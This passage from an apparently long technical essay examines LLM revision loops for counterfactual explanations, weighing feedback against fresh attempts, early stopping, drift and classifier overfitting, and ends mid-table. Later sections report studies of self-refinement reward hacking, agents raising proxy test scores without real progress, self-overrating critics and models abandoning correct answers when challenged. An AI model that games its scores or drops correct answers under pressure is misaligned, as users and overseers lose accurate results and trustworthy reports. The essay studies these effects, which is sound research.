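Nobody would deploy a classifier with reversed labels, but it stands in for the individual decisions that an ordinary classifier gets wrong, which are often the ones people want explained. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing every such method on both an accurate and an inaccurate classifier. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't include a reversed classifier, so we don't know whether several rounds of feedback would lead a generator to detect the reversal. Confidence scores might help, since the classifier's confidence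 in the target label would fall whenever an edit went the wrong way.

### Other loops for counterfactuals

Some newer systems also test what else an edit has changed. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model explains its own predictions by altering one concept at a time. In the paper's example, the model reads a short text about a papaya and classifies the fruit as tasty or not. The model first rates the papaya's softness and colour. It then rewrites the text to change only the softness, producing "Today I ate a bright orange, firm papaya", and rates both concepts again.

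The program accepts the new text if the softness rating has changed as intended and no more than a set number of other ratings have changed. An analysis then uses the accepted texts and the model's prediction for each to estimate which concepts the prediction depends on.

This is a loop of proposals and verdicts, with no written criticism. It improves on iFlip by addressing wrong reasons. If the prediction changes while colour stays the same, softness is a much more plausible cause than any single phrase is in the Gold Fields story. The weakness is that the same model writes and rates the text, so a blind spot could affect both steps. The tolerance for unintended changes also matters. The papaya example allows one, and colour is the only other concept, so no edit could fail that part of the test.

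Multi-agent systems divide the work among several language models or roles. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a "Narrator" rewrites an explanation in response to several critics. This loop improves the prose around an explanation but does not change any counterfactual.

A revision loop could also take feedback from the person who receives the explanation. Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues (2025) point out that many methods treat every feature as freely changeable, although people can't change their age or credit history and can change some other features only indirectly or with great effort. A loan applicant could probably spot an unrealistic suggestion at once, whereas a classifier's label can't show whether a change is realistic.

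## Whether the gain comes from the feedback or from trying again

iFlip usually changes more labels than FIZLE and CGG, but the content of its feedback is only one possible source of the gain. The others are its first prompt, its extra attempts and the classifier's check on each draft.

Someone who just wants a valid counterfactual doesn't need to know whether the generator corrected a draft or happened to write a better one on its fourth try. But the difference affects how long the process takes, since written criticism is slow to produce. It also affects how much improvement to expect on unsupported content and wrong reasons. Usually there is no reliable check for these, so a loop can't keep generating drafts until one passes, and any improvement has to come from the feedback.

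### Taking the feedback away

Wang and colleagues tested whether the feedback matters using OLMo 2 7B, the smallest of their generators. In one version, the generator revises its last draft without feedback, though the loop still stops once the classifier returns the target label. In another, it receives a list of randomly selected words presented as influential. In a third, it receives the words that an attribution method ranks as least influential. The table gives the label flip rates, with SHAP as the attribution method.

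| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | Premises | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Least influential words | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% |
| Most influential words | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Written self-criticism | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

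Written criticism made a large difference only for premises, where it raised the flip rate by 13 percentage points. On news and hypotheses, the generator did slightly better with no feedback. When the feedback was random words, the flip rate was 5.9 points higher than with criticism on news, 3.4 points higher on premises, and at most 1.4 points lower on the other two tasks. For premises, random words produced the highest flip rate of any feedback in the study.

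These rates come without margins of error. Most of them are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit about 500 texts per task, and at that size a gap of five or six points on the harder tasks could be chance. So random words may not be better than the model's own criticism. But on premises, random words beat no feedback by 16 points, which is much too large a gap to be chance, even though they contain no information about the classifier.

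A plausible explanation is that the random list changes the prompt from round to round and leads the generator to revise parts of the text it would otherwise have left alone, so each revision differs more from the last. If this is right, much of the benefit of "feedback" on premises comes from variety.

Some evidence suggests that true information also helps. On hypotheses, the classifier's confidence did six points better than random words. Wang and colleagues report that, across the four attribution methods, pointing to the most influential words gave a flip rate about 1% higher than pointing to the least influential ones, with 11% fewer edits. A correct list of influential words might therefore be more useful for keeping edits small than for changing the label.

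With OLMo as the generator, FIZLE's flip rate averaged 40% over the four tasks. iFlip averaged 78% with written criticism and 75% without feedback, so removing the feedback reduced its advantage over FIZLE by about a tenth.

That figure might not hold for stronger generators. Qwen3 32B flipped 75% of labels on hypotheses when given written criticism and 56% when given the classifier's confidence. This gap is much larger than any between the kinds of feedback given to OLMo on that task. Wang and colleagues report no comparable run without feedback for Qwen, so it is unclear how much of the 75% depends on the criticism.

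### Loops that hardly run

On film reviews, feedback could have had little effect, because the loop averaged only 0.01 to 0.13 revisions and nearly every success was a first draft.

Other revision loops also stop early, for worse reasons. *ATLAS* (2026), which uses Self-Refine as a baseline, reports that the critic often accepts the first draft, so the loop ends after one round of criticism on most questions. Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports an extreme case with Reflexion, in which a model retries only if it judges its answer wrong. A model with 1.5 billion parameters judged all 300 of its answers to mathematics questions correct and never retried. Its score looked good for the compute it used because the method had become a single attempt.

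iFlip stops for a sound reason, because the classifier has confirmed that the label is the intended one. But a final score alone can't distinguish a loop that corrects drafts from one that rarely starts. Mirzaei recommends that researchers report how often the loop runs, and Wang and colleagues do.

### How far repeated attempts should get

To show progress over the rounds, Wang and colleagues define a measure called flip@k, the share of texts for which at least one of the first k attempts changed the label:

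flip@k = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[zᵢ⁽¹⁾ + … + zᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ 1]

Here zᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is 1 if attempt t on text i changed the label and 0 otherwise. Another attempt adds 0 or 1 to the sum, so a text that counts as a success at k also counts at k + 1. The measure therefore can't fall as k grows, however poor the feedback is.

Wang and colleagues plot flip@k for up to 15 rounds and interpret the rising curves as evidence of "feedback-driven self-correction". But a generator that ignored the feedback and wrote a new draft each round would also produce a rising curve. The curves support their interpretation only if they rise faster than they would with uninformed attempts.

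If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, then:

flip@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 30% and six attempts, this gives 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Those numbers roughly match the premise task, where the first drafts flipped slightly fewer than 30% of labels and the generator could revise up to five times. Yet without feedback the flip rate reached only 50.8%, which is what independent attempts would produce if each succeeded about 11% of the time.

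The failures are therefore correlated, which could happen in two ways. Some premises may be harder than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 60% of the time on half the premises and never on the other half. First drafts would then succeed 30% of the time overall, but at least one of six independent attempts would succeed only 49.8% of the time, very close to the observed rate. Alternatively, the generator may repeat its mistakes because each revision starts from the draft that just failed.

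These explanations call for different remedies, but flip rates alone can't distinguish between them. More attempts of any kind won't help with a text the generator can't flip, but starting again from the original might work if the generator is stuck on a bad draft.

Differences in difficulty between texts and generators getting stuck on earlier drafts probably both play a part. CGV, in which Nguyen and colleagues sample separate drafts and let the classifier choose, avoids the second problem because no draft depends on another. Llama 3.1 8B changed about 45% of labels on sentence pairs in a single attempt, so if all pairs were equally hard, ten drafts should almost always have included a success. CGV reached only 84%, which suggests that some pairs were much harder than others. Random words would hardly help with texts that are impossible to flip, so their effect on iFlip's premises suggests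 that some generators do get stuck.

In one of iFlip's failures, the premise describes a ballerina standing on the toes of one foot, and the hypothesis is "The ballerina hates this." The classifier labels the pair a contradiction, and the generator has to edit the premise to make it neutral. Its first draft adds a busy city outside the studio window, and the next four put her in a packed theatre, in a park at sunrise, on a city stage and on a beach. The label never changes, and the drafts alter the scenery but not the relevant part of the premise. In all five she "stands gracefully", and none suggests that she might dislike what she is doing.

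### Which parts of the written criticism matter

Wang and colleagues also varied the prompt for written criticism, this time with Qwen3 32B, reducing one requirement in each variant.

| Criticism prompt | Film reviews | News topics | Premises | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.0% | 73.2% | 59.6% | 75.4% |
| Less specific word suggestions | 98.0% | 79.9% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| Less explanation of the labels | 98.5% | 77.4% | 57.3% | 68.8% |
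| Less aggressive edits | 94.5% | 71.9% | 51.8% | 77.4% |
| Shorter criticism | 98.0% | 74.9% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

They conclude that the criticism works because it is detailed and the generator can act on it. The sharp fall with shorter criticism supports this for sentence pairs, although the identical rates for premises and hypotheses might be a copying error. The first variant is evidence against it, because asking for fewer suggestions of specific words, the most actionable part of the criticism, did no visible harm.

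Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. The researchers seem to have tested the variants on fewer texts than the full prompt, since the variants' rates all match counts out of 199 and the full prompt's match counts out of 500. If so, gaps of up to about seven points could be due to chance.

The large effect of the criticism's length has more than one possible explanation. A generator that writes a long analysis does more reasoning before it revises, which might help regardless of what the analysis contains. It may also make larger edits. With shorter criticism, the similarity between counterfactual and original rose from 0.895 to 0.922 for premises, so smaller edits may account for some of the lost flips. A test with equally long criticism of some other text would help separate these effects.

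### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of feedback would give two systems the same first prompt, the same number of drafts and the same classifier to check them. One would revise its failed drafts using feedback, while the other would discard them and start again from the original text. Any difference in flip rate would then come from the revision. A third system, given its failed draft and an uninformative message, would show how much of that difference depends on what the feedback contains.

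iFlip's version without feedback doesn't fill the second role, because it still revises the last draft. Equal numbers of drafts would also favour written criticism, which needs an extra call to the generator before every revision. OLMo took nearly three times as long with criticism as with the classifier's confidence, and could have used that time to write more drafts. The comparison should include similarity too, since a system with several valid drafts can return the one closest to the original, as CGV does.

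No published study seems to have compared feedback with simply trying again for counterfactual explanations. Several have done so for planning, programming and mathematics, where a program can also check the answer.

### Planning puzzles and computer programs

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) separates the effects of repeated attempts, checking and feedback most clearly, though it tested GPT-4, now an old model. It used 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must give connected points different colours. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with unfamiliar names. The table gives the share of problems solved, with up to 15 attempts in every column after the first.

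| Task | One attempt | Most common of 15 answers | Fresh attempts, checked | Revision, told only "wrong" | Revision, told the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 6% | 28% | 36% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 14% | 40% | 38% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 42% | 68% | 60% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 4% | 9% | 10% | 8% |

Making fifteen attempts and taking the most common answer achieved almost nothing. Using a reliable checker to pick out a correct answer instead achieved most of what the more elaborate loops did. Pointing out the model's first error made a clear difference only in Blocksworld, where it raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. The same information didn't help when the names were unfamiliar, so perhaps the model can use feedback only when the subject is familiar enough.

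In newer experiments with small programming models, revision did worse than starting again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder models 378 programming tasks and up to eight retries after a failed first attempt. In one condition, the model received only the original task again. In the other three, it saw its failed program with either a notice that it had failed, the test results, or the test results and an instruction to diagnose the fault first.

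The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of tasks when it started over and 68.8% in each of the other three conditions. At 3 billion parameters, starting over led by 3 to 7 points. At 7 billion, all four conditions finished between 80% and 83%. Test results never made a statistically detectable difference compared with the bare notice. If Verma had compared the test results only with a single attempt, as many studies do, they would have appeared to add 12.2 points for the smallest model.

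Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models given their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. The loss was larger for models whose first attempts were worse. iFlip's generator is also given its last failed draft, so it could have the same problem. A counterfactual should stay close to the original, but the original is already in the prompt, and staying close to a failed draft doesn't have the same benefit.

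*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using only the 290 combinations of task and model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests. The models solved 26 of these cases when they started again, and 18 fewer when they were shown only the failed program. Adding facts from running the program brought the total back to 26, and did better than adding generic text in the same format. The content of the feedback therefore mattered here, unlike in Verma's experiment, but it only made up for the harm done by showing the failed program.

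Mirzaei compared methods at equal numbers of generated tokens, including those in the critiques. No method reliably beat repeated sampling with a majority vote in any of 36 comparisons on mathematics questions. In ten, a method did reliably worse, though only two of those results survived the strictest statistical correction. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine was still 3.6 and 6.3 points behind majority voting on the two benchmarks.

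Mirzaei notes that majority voting isn't available for prose, where no two answers are the same, so self-criticism might do better there. Counterfactuals are also prose, but running the explained model on them identifies the valid ones without a vote, so repeated sampling remains a strong alternative to self-criticism.

### Stronger models

These experiments mostly used models far smaller than the best of 2026, which may use feedback much better. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to meet requirements such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed everything still wrong, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%.

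That is encouraging for loops with strong generators, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test fresh attempts, so their results don't show how much the feedback contributed. The feedback they used was also unusually informative. A message that a text is three words too long nearly specifies the correction, whereas a classifier's 80% confidence in the wrong label doesn't indicate what to change.

The weaker models often got stuck repeating earlier drafts. Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of requirement, contained an exact repeat. When two models started repeating themselves on word-count requirements, the researchers deleted the earlier conversation and kept only the current draft and its feedback. This made the models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to stop repeating on the next step, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points. iFlip already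 leaves out earlier drafts, so it presumably already has whatever benefit this provides.

Fresh attempts may also help stronger models less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer models generally gain less from parallel attempts on all five of its benchmarks. Results conflict on whether refinement beats parallel attempts when a model reasons without an outside checker. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that successive refinement beat parallel voting by 6.6 to 8.9 points at equal token budgets, using Qwen3 30B on difficult science questions. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the reverse on competition mathematics. It also finds that simply asking the model "Please re-answer" worked better than asking it to fix the problems it had found in its answer. This resembles the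 result with iFlip's random words.

For ordinary prose, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared answers that a model rewrote using a user's complaint with answers it rewrote from scratch. The answers that used the complaint won only 48% of the time, even when the evaluation took the complaint into account.

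## How further rounds introduce errors

Much of the gain from a revision loop comes from repeated attempts, but extra rounds can also break a draft that already works. iFlip avoids this by returning a draft as soon as the classifier gives it the target label. Wang and colleagues also ran the loop without this rule, so the generator kept revising after it had succeeded.

### iFlip without early stopping

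The generator in these runs was OLMo 2 7B. The table compares final drafts with and without early stopping for two types of feedback, the classifier's confidence and written criticism. Similarity is the cosine similarity to the original text.

| Task | Feedback | Flip rate, stopping early | Flip rate, not stopping | Similarity, stopping early | Similarity, not stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
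| Film reviews | Confidence | 96.4% | 67.7% | 0.809 | 0.774 |
| Film reviews | Criticism | 98.4% | 98.0% | 0.822 | 0.747 |
| News topics | Confidence | 78.4% | 50.7% | 0.503 | 0.539 |
| News topics | Criticism | 73.5% | 54.8% | 0.515 | 0.499 |
| Premises | Confidence | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.854 | 0.860 |
| Premises | Criticism | 63.8% | 38.7% | 0.879 | 0.844 |
| Hypotheses | Confidence | 82.6% | 56.0% | 0.870 | 0.873 |
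| Hypotheses | Criticism | 77.0% | 54.6% | 0.901 | 0.903 |

The flip rate fell in all 24 combinations of task and feedback, including the four kinds of word lists. Wang and colleagues attribute this to later rounds making valid drafts invalid, and their plot of round-to-round changes shows many drafts going from success to failure.

On film reviews, the loop with confidence feedback did worse than no loop. At least about 85% of OLMo's first drafts changed the label, but only 67.7% of the final drafts did. On premises, fewer than 30% of first drafts worked and the final rate was 34%, which means that later rounds undid most of the repairs.

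The prompts may explain why written criticism did so much better on film reviews. Once a draft has the target label, the confidence prompt instructs the generator to make its edits smaller without losing that label. This moves the text back towards the decision boundary, but the generator has no information about where the boundary is. The written-criticism prompts leave out the fact that the draft has succeeded and call for improvements that would achieve the target label. A review that has already turned negative therefore probably becomes more negative, which keeps it valid but moves it further from the original, much as "disappointing" became "utterly terrible" in Self-Refine's example. Sentence pairs have no such scale, which may be why criticism didn't stop valid drafts from losing their target label there.

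In one example from the appendix, the generator replaces a valid draft with an invalid one. The premise describes a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground, and the generator has to edit the hypothesis, "A man making designs in the dirt outside", so that it contradicts the premise. Its second attempt is "A man is carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors", and BERT labels the pair a contradiction. Early stopping would have ended the loop there. The third version adds that a man in a robe is making designs outside. This brings back part of the original text, but also the scene that the edit had removed, and the label returns to neutral.

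The fourth version also includes the phrase "total contradiction to the original scene", and the fifth includes a similar remark. These comments are about the task and make no sense in a description of a man and a carpet. In this example, the extra rounds added unsupported content as well as a false flip, though Wang and colleagues didn't count how often this happened.

Their other example is less convincing. The printed text is identical to the original in all five rounds, yet BERT's label alternates between neutral and contradiction. Wang and colleagues interpret this as instability near the decision boundary, but a classifier like BERT normally gives identical texts the same label, so either the printed versions omit a small difference or something else in the setup varied.

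### What a round keeps and what it repairs

A little arithmetic shows when another round does more harm than good. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, divide self-correction into keeping right answers, which they call confidence, and correcting wrong ones, which they call critique. The same division works for counterfactuals. Let v(t) be the share of drafts that are valid after t rounds, c the probability that a round keeps a valid draft valid, and r the probability that it repairs an invalid one. Then:

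v(t+1) = c·v(t) + r·(1 − v(t))

Suppose each round of revision leaves a share c = 0.8 of the valid drafts valid and repairs a share r = 0.3 of the invalid ones. If 80 of 100 first drafts are valid, the next round leaves 64 of those 80 valid and repairs 6 of the other 20, for a total of 70 valid drafts. Another round lowers the total to 65.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out where this process ends. If c and r stay the same from round to round, the valid share approaches:

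r / (1 − c + r)

In the example the limit is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by c − r, which here halves it. The limit doesn't depend on the starting point. If only 20 of the 100 first drafts had been valid, the same loop would have climbed towards 60. Unnecessary revision therefore does the most harm when the generator writes good first drafts.

Verified early stopping changes c to 1, because the program never sends a valid draft back. The formula becomes:

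v(t) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ·(1 − v(0))

With stopping, the valid share rises from 80% to 86% after one round and about 97% after five, compared with about 61% after five rounds without stopping. It approaches 100% with more rounds only if the generator is equally likely to repair every invalid draft, which doesn't seem true of iFlip's premises.

The formula can also give a rough estimate of what happened to those premises. With confidence feedback and early stopping, the flip rate rose from about 30% to 66% in five revisions, which is what would happen if each round repaired about 13% of failed drafts. If the repair rate was the same without early stopping, the loop must have made about a quarter of its valid drafts invalid in each round to end at 34%. This estimate treats all premises as equally hard and every label change as a success.

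Yang and colleagues measured both rates for eleven models by asking them ordinary questions twice. On school arithmetic, Llama 3 8B kept 91.7% of its right answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% and corrected 23.9%, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had so few wrong answers to correct that it lost more right answers than it gained. Its limit by the formula is about 88%, below its starting accuracy.

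Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. When prompted to look for errors, Llama 3 8B corrected 48.7% of its wrong answers on average across three datasets, up from 29.3%, but kept 67.8% of its right ones, down from 90.9%. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the opposite effects. Fine-tuning on examples of both keeping and correcting answers improved both rates.

The later paper tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets. Predictions based on a single round closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. The model received only its latest answer, as iFlip's generator does, but the feedback was intrinsic, so the paper did not test how well the formula fits loops with external feedback.

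Wang and colleagues cite this work when introducing their confidence feedback, but define confidence differently. Yang and colleagues use the word to mean the ability to keep a right answer. In iFlip, it is the probability that BERT assigns to its own label. A generator that receives this probability can still discard a valid draft, and on film reviews it did so more often with this feedback than with any other kind.

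Stopping at the first valid draft also has a drawback, since that draft may contain more edits than necessary. A program could instead keep generating drafts and return the valid one closest to the original text, as CGV does with its samples, so a later invalid draft wouldn't affect the result. Wang and colleagues conclude that refinement after success isn't beneficial, but they don't report testing this approach.

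### Drift from the original text

A loop that stops once it succeeds can still change a text too much before then. Wang and colleagues found that, with Llama 3.3 70B and written criticism, similarity to the original fell faster after the fourth round. They suggest three or four rounds for applications where the text needs to stay close to the original, although their main experiments allow five.

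This may partly reflect which texts are still being revised. Early stopping removes the easy ones, so by the fifth round the generator works only on texts on which several edits have failed, and these may need larger edits. The runs without early stopping avoid this problem because every text goes through the later rounds. In those runs, similarity fell on film reviews with all six kinds of feedback, by 0.02 to 0.08. On the other tasks it hardly changed with most kinds of feedback and sometimes rose. Continued revision therefore doesn't always cause drift. The clearest cases involve written criticism, which lowered similarity on three of the four tasks.

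The generator may also add new details when a draft fails, as it did with the ballerina, and iFlip's stopping rule doesn't penalise this. Each addition is another detail that could be unsupported.

The extra rounds tended to make the text more fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, fell in 18 of the 24 combinations when early stopping was off, while the flip rate fell in all of them. A reader judging the drafts by how natural they sound might well have thought the loop was working.

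### Fitting to one classifier

A draft can also pass because of a quirk in the classifier that checks it. To see how often a flip carries over to another classifier, Wang and colleagues tested counterfactuals made for BERT on RoBERTa. The table gives flip rates with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and written criticism as iFlip's feedback. FIZLE writes a single draft and does not check it.

| Task | iFlip for BERT, tested on BERT | iFlip for BERT, tested on RoBERTa | iFlip for RoBERTa, tested on RoBERTa | FIZLE, tested on BERT | FIZLE, tested on RoBERTa |
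|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6% | 94.2% | 100% | 92.4% | 95.6% |
| News topics | 90.0% | 78.2% | 91.5% | 41.6% | 34.5% |
| Premises | 56.6% | 62.4% | 73.0% | 40.2% | 75.9% |
| Hypotheses | 68.0% | 72.6% | 81.5% | 53.4% | 82.1% |

For sentence pairs, iFlip's texts changed RoBERTa's label more often than BERT's, apparently because RoBERTa's label is easier to change on this task. Texts that iFlip made specifically for RoBERTa are a fairer comparison, and they changed its label more often on every task, by 6 to 13 percentage points. Part of iFlip's success therefore depends on the particular classifier in the loop.

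FIZLE's results on sentence pairs are more surprising. In five of the six comparisons across the three generators, its unchecked drafts changed RoBERTa's label more often than any version of iFlip made for BERT, and the sixth was almost a tie. With Llama, at least 36% of FIZLE's edited premises changed RoBERTa's label but not BERT's. iFlip would have sent these drafts back for revision, though many may have been good edits that BERT misclassified, like the one that moved the girl indoors with her scooter. The loop then keeps revising until an edit changes BERT's label, and the resulting sentence may be worse.

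But methods that don't loop can also fit to one classifier. CGG writes a single draft using the words that matter most to a classifier. With Llama on news, it changed 74.8% of RoBERTa's labels when it used the words that mattered most to RoBERTa, and 51.6% when it used those that mattered most to BERT. This gap is larger than iFlip's.

Wang and colleagues claim that counterfactuals transfer between classifiers mainly because early stopping prevents the generator from overfitting to one decision boundary. This is plausible, since a generator that stops sooner has less time to overfit. But their tables don't show whether it is true, because no transfer experiment includes a run without early stopping.

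If anything, the argument in the paper's appendix supports the opposite conclusion. According to the appendix, iFlip and Causal What-Ifs change fewer of RoBERTa's labels when they work with BERT than when they work with RoBERTa. This is evidence that checking a draft on a classifier helps with that classifier, but not evidence that it helps with others. Causal What-Ifs is also a poor example because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it stops early.

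A further experiment gave the generator BERT's confidence as feedback but used RoBERTa to decide when to stop. On hypotheses, this changed 81.6% of RoBERTa's labels, compared with 83.0% when RoBERTa filled both roles and 67.8% when BERT did. The classifier that decides when to stop therefore affects the result much more than the one that supplies the feedback.

As with the molecules, an edit that flips the label for only one classifier is still valid for that classifier, but it could easily mislead a reader about why the label changed.

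### A critic that overrates its own text

When a model decides which of its own revisions to keep, errors can also build up because the model doesn't detect them. The evidence comes from other tasks, mainly translation and essay writing. The iFlip experiments don't measure this buildup, since the classifier always evaluates the drafts.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Each model translated a sentence, listed the errors in its translation, and revised it, for up to ten rounds. It kept a revision only if its own score for the text went up. The researchers defined self-bias as the average amount by which that score exceeded the true quality:

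bias = (1/n) Σ (model's scoreᵢ − true scoreᵢ)

Scores ran from −25 for a very bad translation to 0 for a perfect one. A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each of three models before and after ten rounds. The student's ratings did not measurably improve, but the bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

In one case, the correct translation described mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this −11. Two revisions changed the style, but the translation still said that "non-diabetic" rats had developed diabetes. The human rater again gave it −11, while GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

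Fluency and understandability improved over the rounds on automatic measures, but accuracy didn't. Similarly, in iFlip's runs without early stopping, the text generally became more fluent as the flip rate fell. Greater fluency after revision is therefore weak evidence that a counterfactual has become more truthful.

"Self-bias" may be too specific a name for what Xu and colleagues measured. Their formula compares a model's score with the true score, so a critic that was equally lenient towards everyone's work would also have a high bias. They did have three models paraphrase another system's translations, and all three overrated the paraphrases more than the originals. But this was mainly because paraphrasing had made the translations worse and the models' scores didn't reflect that.

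Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested the effect of authorship more directly. Four mid-tier models wrote texts that broke an instruction, such as one to include a certain word. A program confirmed the error and found an edit that fixed it. The model that had written the text and a different model in a new conversation then each decided whether to accept the edit. Over 85 drafts, the models that had written the text rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. This difference could easily be chance, so the models showed no sign of defending their own work.

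This result doesn't contradict the translation study. Guey and Bougault chose errors that a program can check, which leaves a model less room to score too generously, and presented a ready-made fix. They didn't test whether models notice their own errors. The outsiders also rejected between 9% and 44% of good edits, depending on the author, which makes the comparison less precise.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, external feedback reduced bias and improved quality in all the models tested. The feedback came from a separate program that had access to a correct translation and pointed out the location and type of each error. Such a program is unrealistic for translation, but the explained model can be used to check for false flips just as reliably.

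### Scores that rise while quality doesn't

A loop that optimises an imperfect score may improve the score without improving the text. Researchers call this reward hacking. The term usually refers to training, where the model's weights change, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect within a single conversation.

One experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model judged each essay against a rubric, a second copy revised it, and the two repeated this five times. Human annotators rated every version against the same rubric on a scale from 1 to 10. Three people rated each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. By the last round the human scores had dropped, but the judge's had not. Grammar and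 punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores rose steadily. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or eventually fell.

The same model's scores were close to the human ones when it read each essay without the earlier conversation. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could see. The judge's scores differed clearly from the human scores when the judge and the author saw the same history, but the difference was not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. Seeing more history wasn't harmful in itself, so the shared context seems to matter most. This fits the finding that a model misjudges its own counterfactuals when it can see the earlier turns, and it suggests that a critic should read a draft in a fresh context.

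GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and its human scores rose again in the later rounds. Xu and colleagues found that bias levelled off after the fifth round for the largest Llama 2 model but kept growing for the smaller ones. Stronger models might therefore be safer critics. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues the reverse for agents that decide when a task is finished, on the grounds that a more capable agent is also better at satisfying a faulty criterion. Both could be true because a stronger model may make fewer errors when judging but exploit the remaining ones more effectively when writing.

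More recent work suggests the problem persists even when the score comes from running a program. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly optimised code. In 73.8% of the runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the agents improved a proxy test score without improving on the real task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations eventually became less accurate while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this. That experiment changed the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about revising a draft.

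When a loop checks its counterfactuals against a model, it can't wrongly count one as valid, because that model's label defines validity. But the loop can invent content to get the label it needs, and a loop that optimises a language model's rating of plausibility could have the same problem as the essays.

### Correct answers abandoned under challenge

Criticism that contains no false statement can still introduce errors if the model takes it as a sign that its answer is wrong. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tested this with ten models, seven classification tasks and five ways of questioning an answer. After a model answered, a simulated user replied with something like "Are you sure?", and the model had to confirm or change its answer. The replies contained no new information about the task.

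Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. Every model lost accuracy, from 1.3 points for Command-XL, which had less room to fall because it started low, to 35.1 for Claude 1.3. GPT-4 lost 6.4 points. All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still lost accuracy because most of their first answers were right and some changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

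The size of the drop depended on the wording of the challenge. It was 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" A critique prompt that presupposes a fault might therefore do more harm than a neutral request to check.

These models all date from 2023, and newer ones may be better at keeping correct answers when challenged. Guey and Bougault cite one 2025 study in which models resisted correct feedback and another in which they gave in to a user's objections. When Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on conversations in which half the challenges were justified, its average loss fell from 9.5 points to 3.8. They point out that a model trained never to change its answer would lose nothing but would also never correct a mistake.

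It is unclear how much of iFlip's loss without early stopping comes from the generator giving in to a challenge. The confidence prompt states that the draft has the desired label, so it poses no challenge. The written-criticism prompt is closer to Laban and colleagues' setup, because it calls for improvements even when the draft is already valid and offers no option to leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues could test this by adding that option and rerunning the loop without early stopping.

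## Revising the written explanation that accompanies a counterfactual

A counterfactual usually comes with a written explanation of what changed and what the change means. The loops described so far, including iFlip's written-criticism loop, revise the altered input. The explanation needs its own checks because a valid counterfactual can still come with one that describes a change that wasn't made, omits a real change or gives a wrong reason for the prediction.

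Fredes and Vitrià (2024), in *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, print an example with several such errors. They trained a classifier to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and used a conventional search program to find counterfactuals for people whom it had placed below that line. GPT-4o then had to explain the results in plain language. One of these people was a married white man of 41 with a school education, who worked 30 hours a week in a blue-collar job for a private employer. Five altered versions of his record moved him above $50,000:

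| Counterfactual | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | professional school, 16 hours a week |
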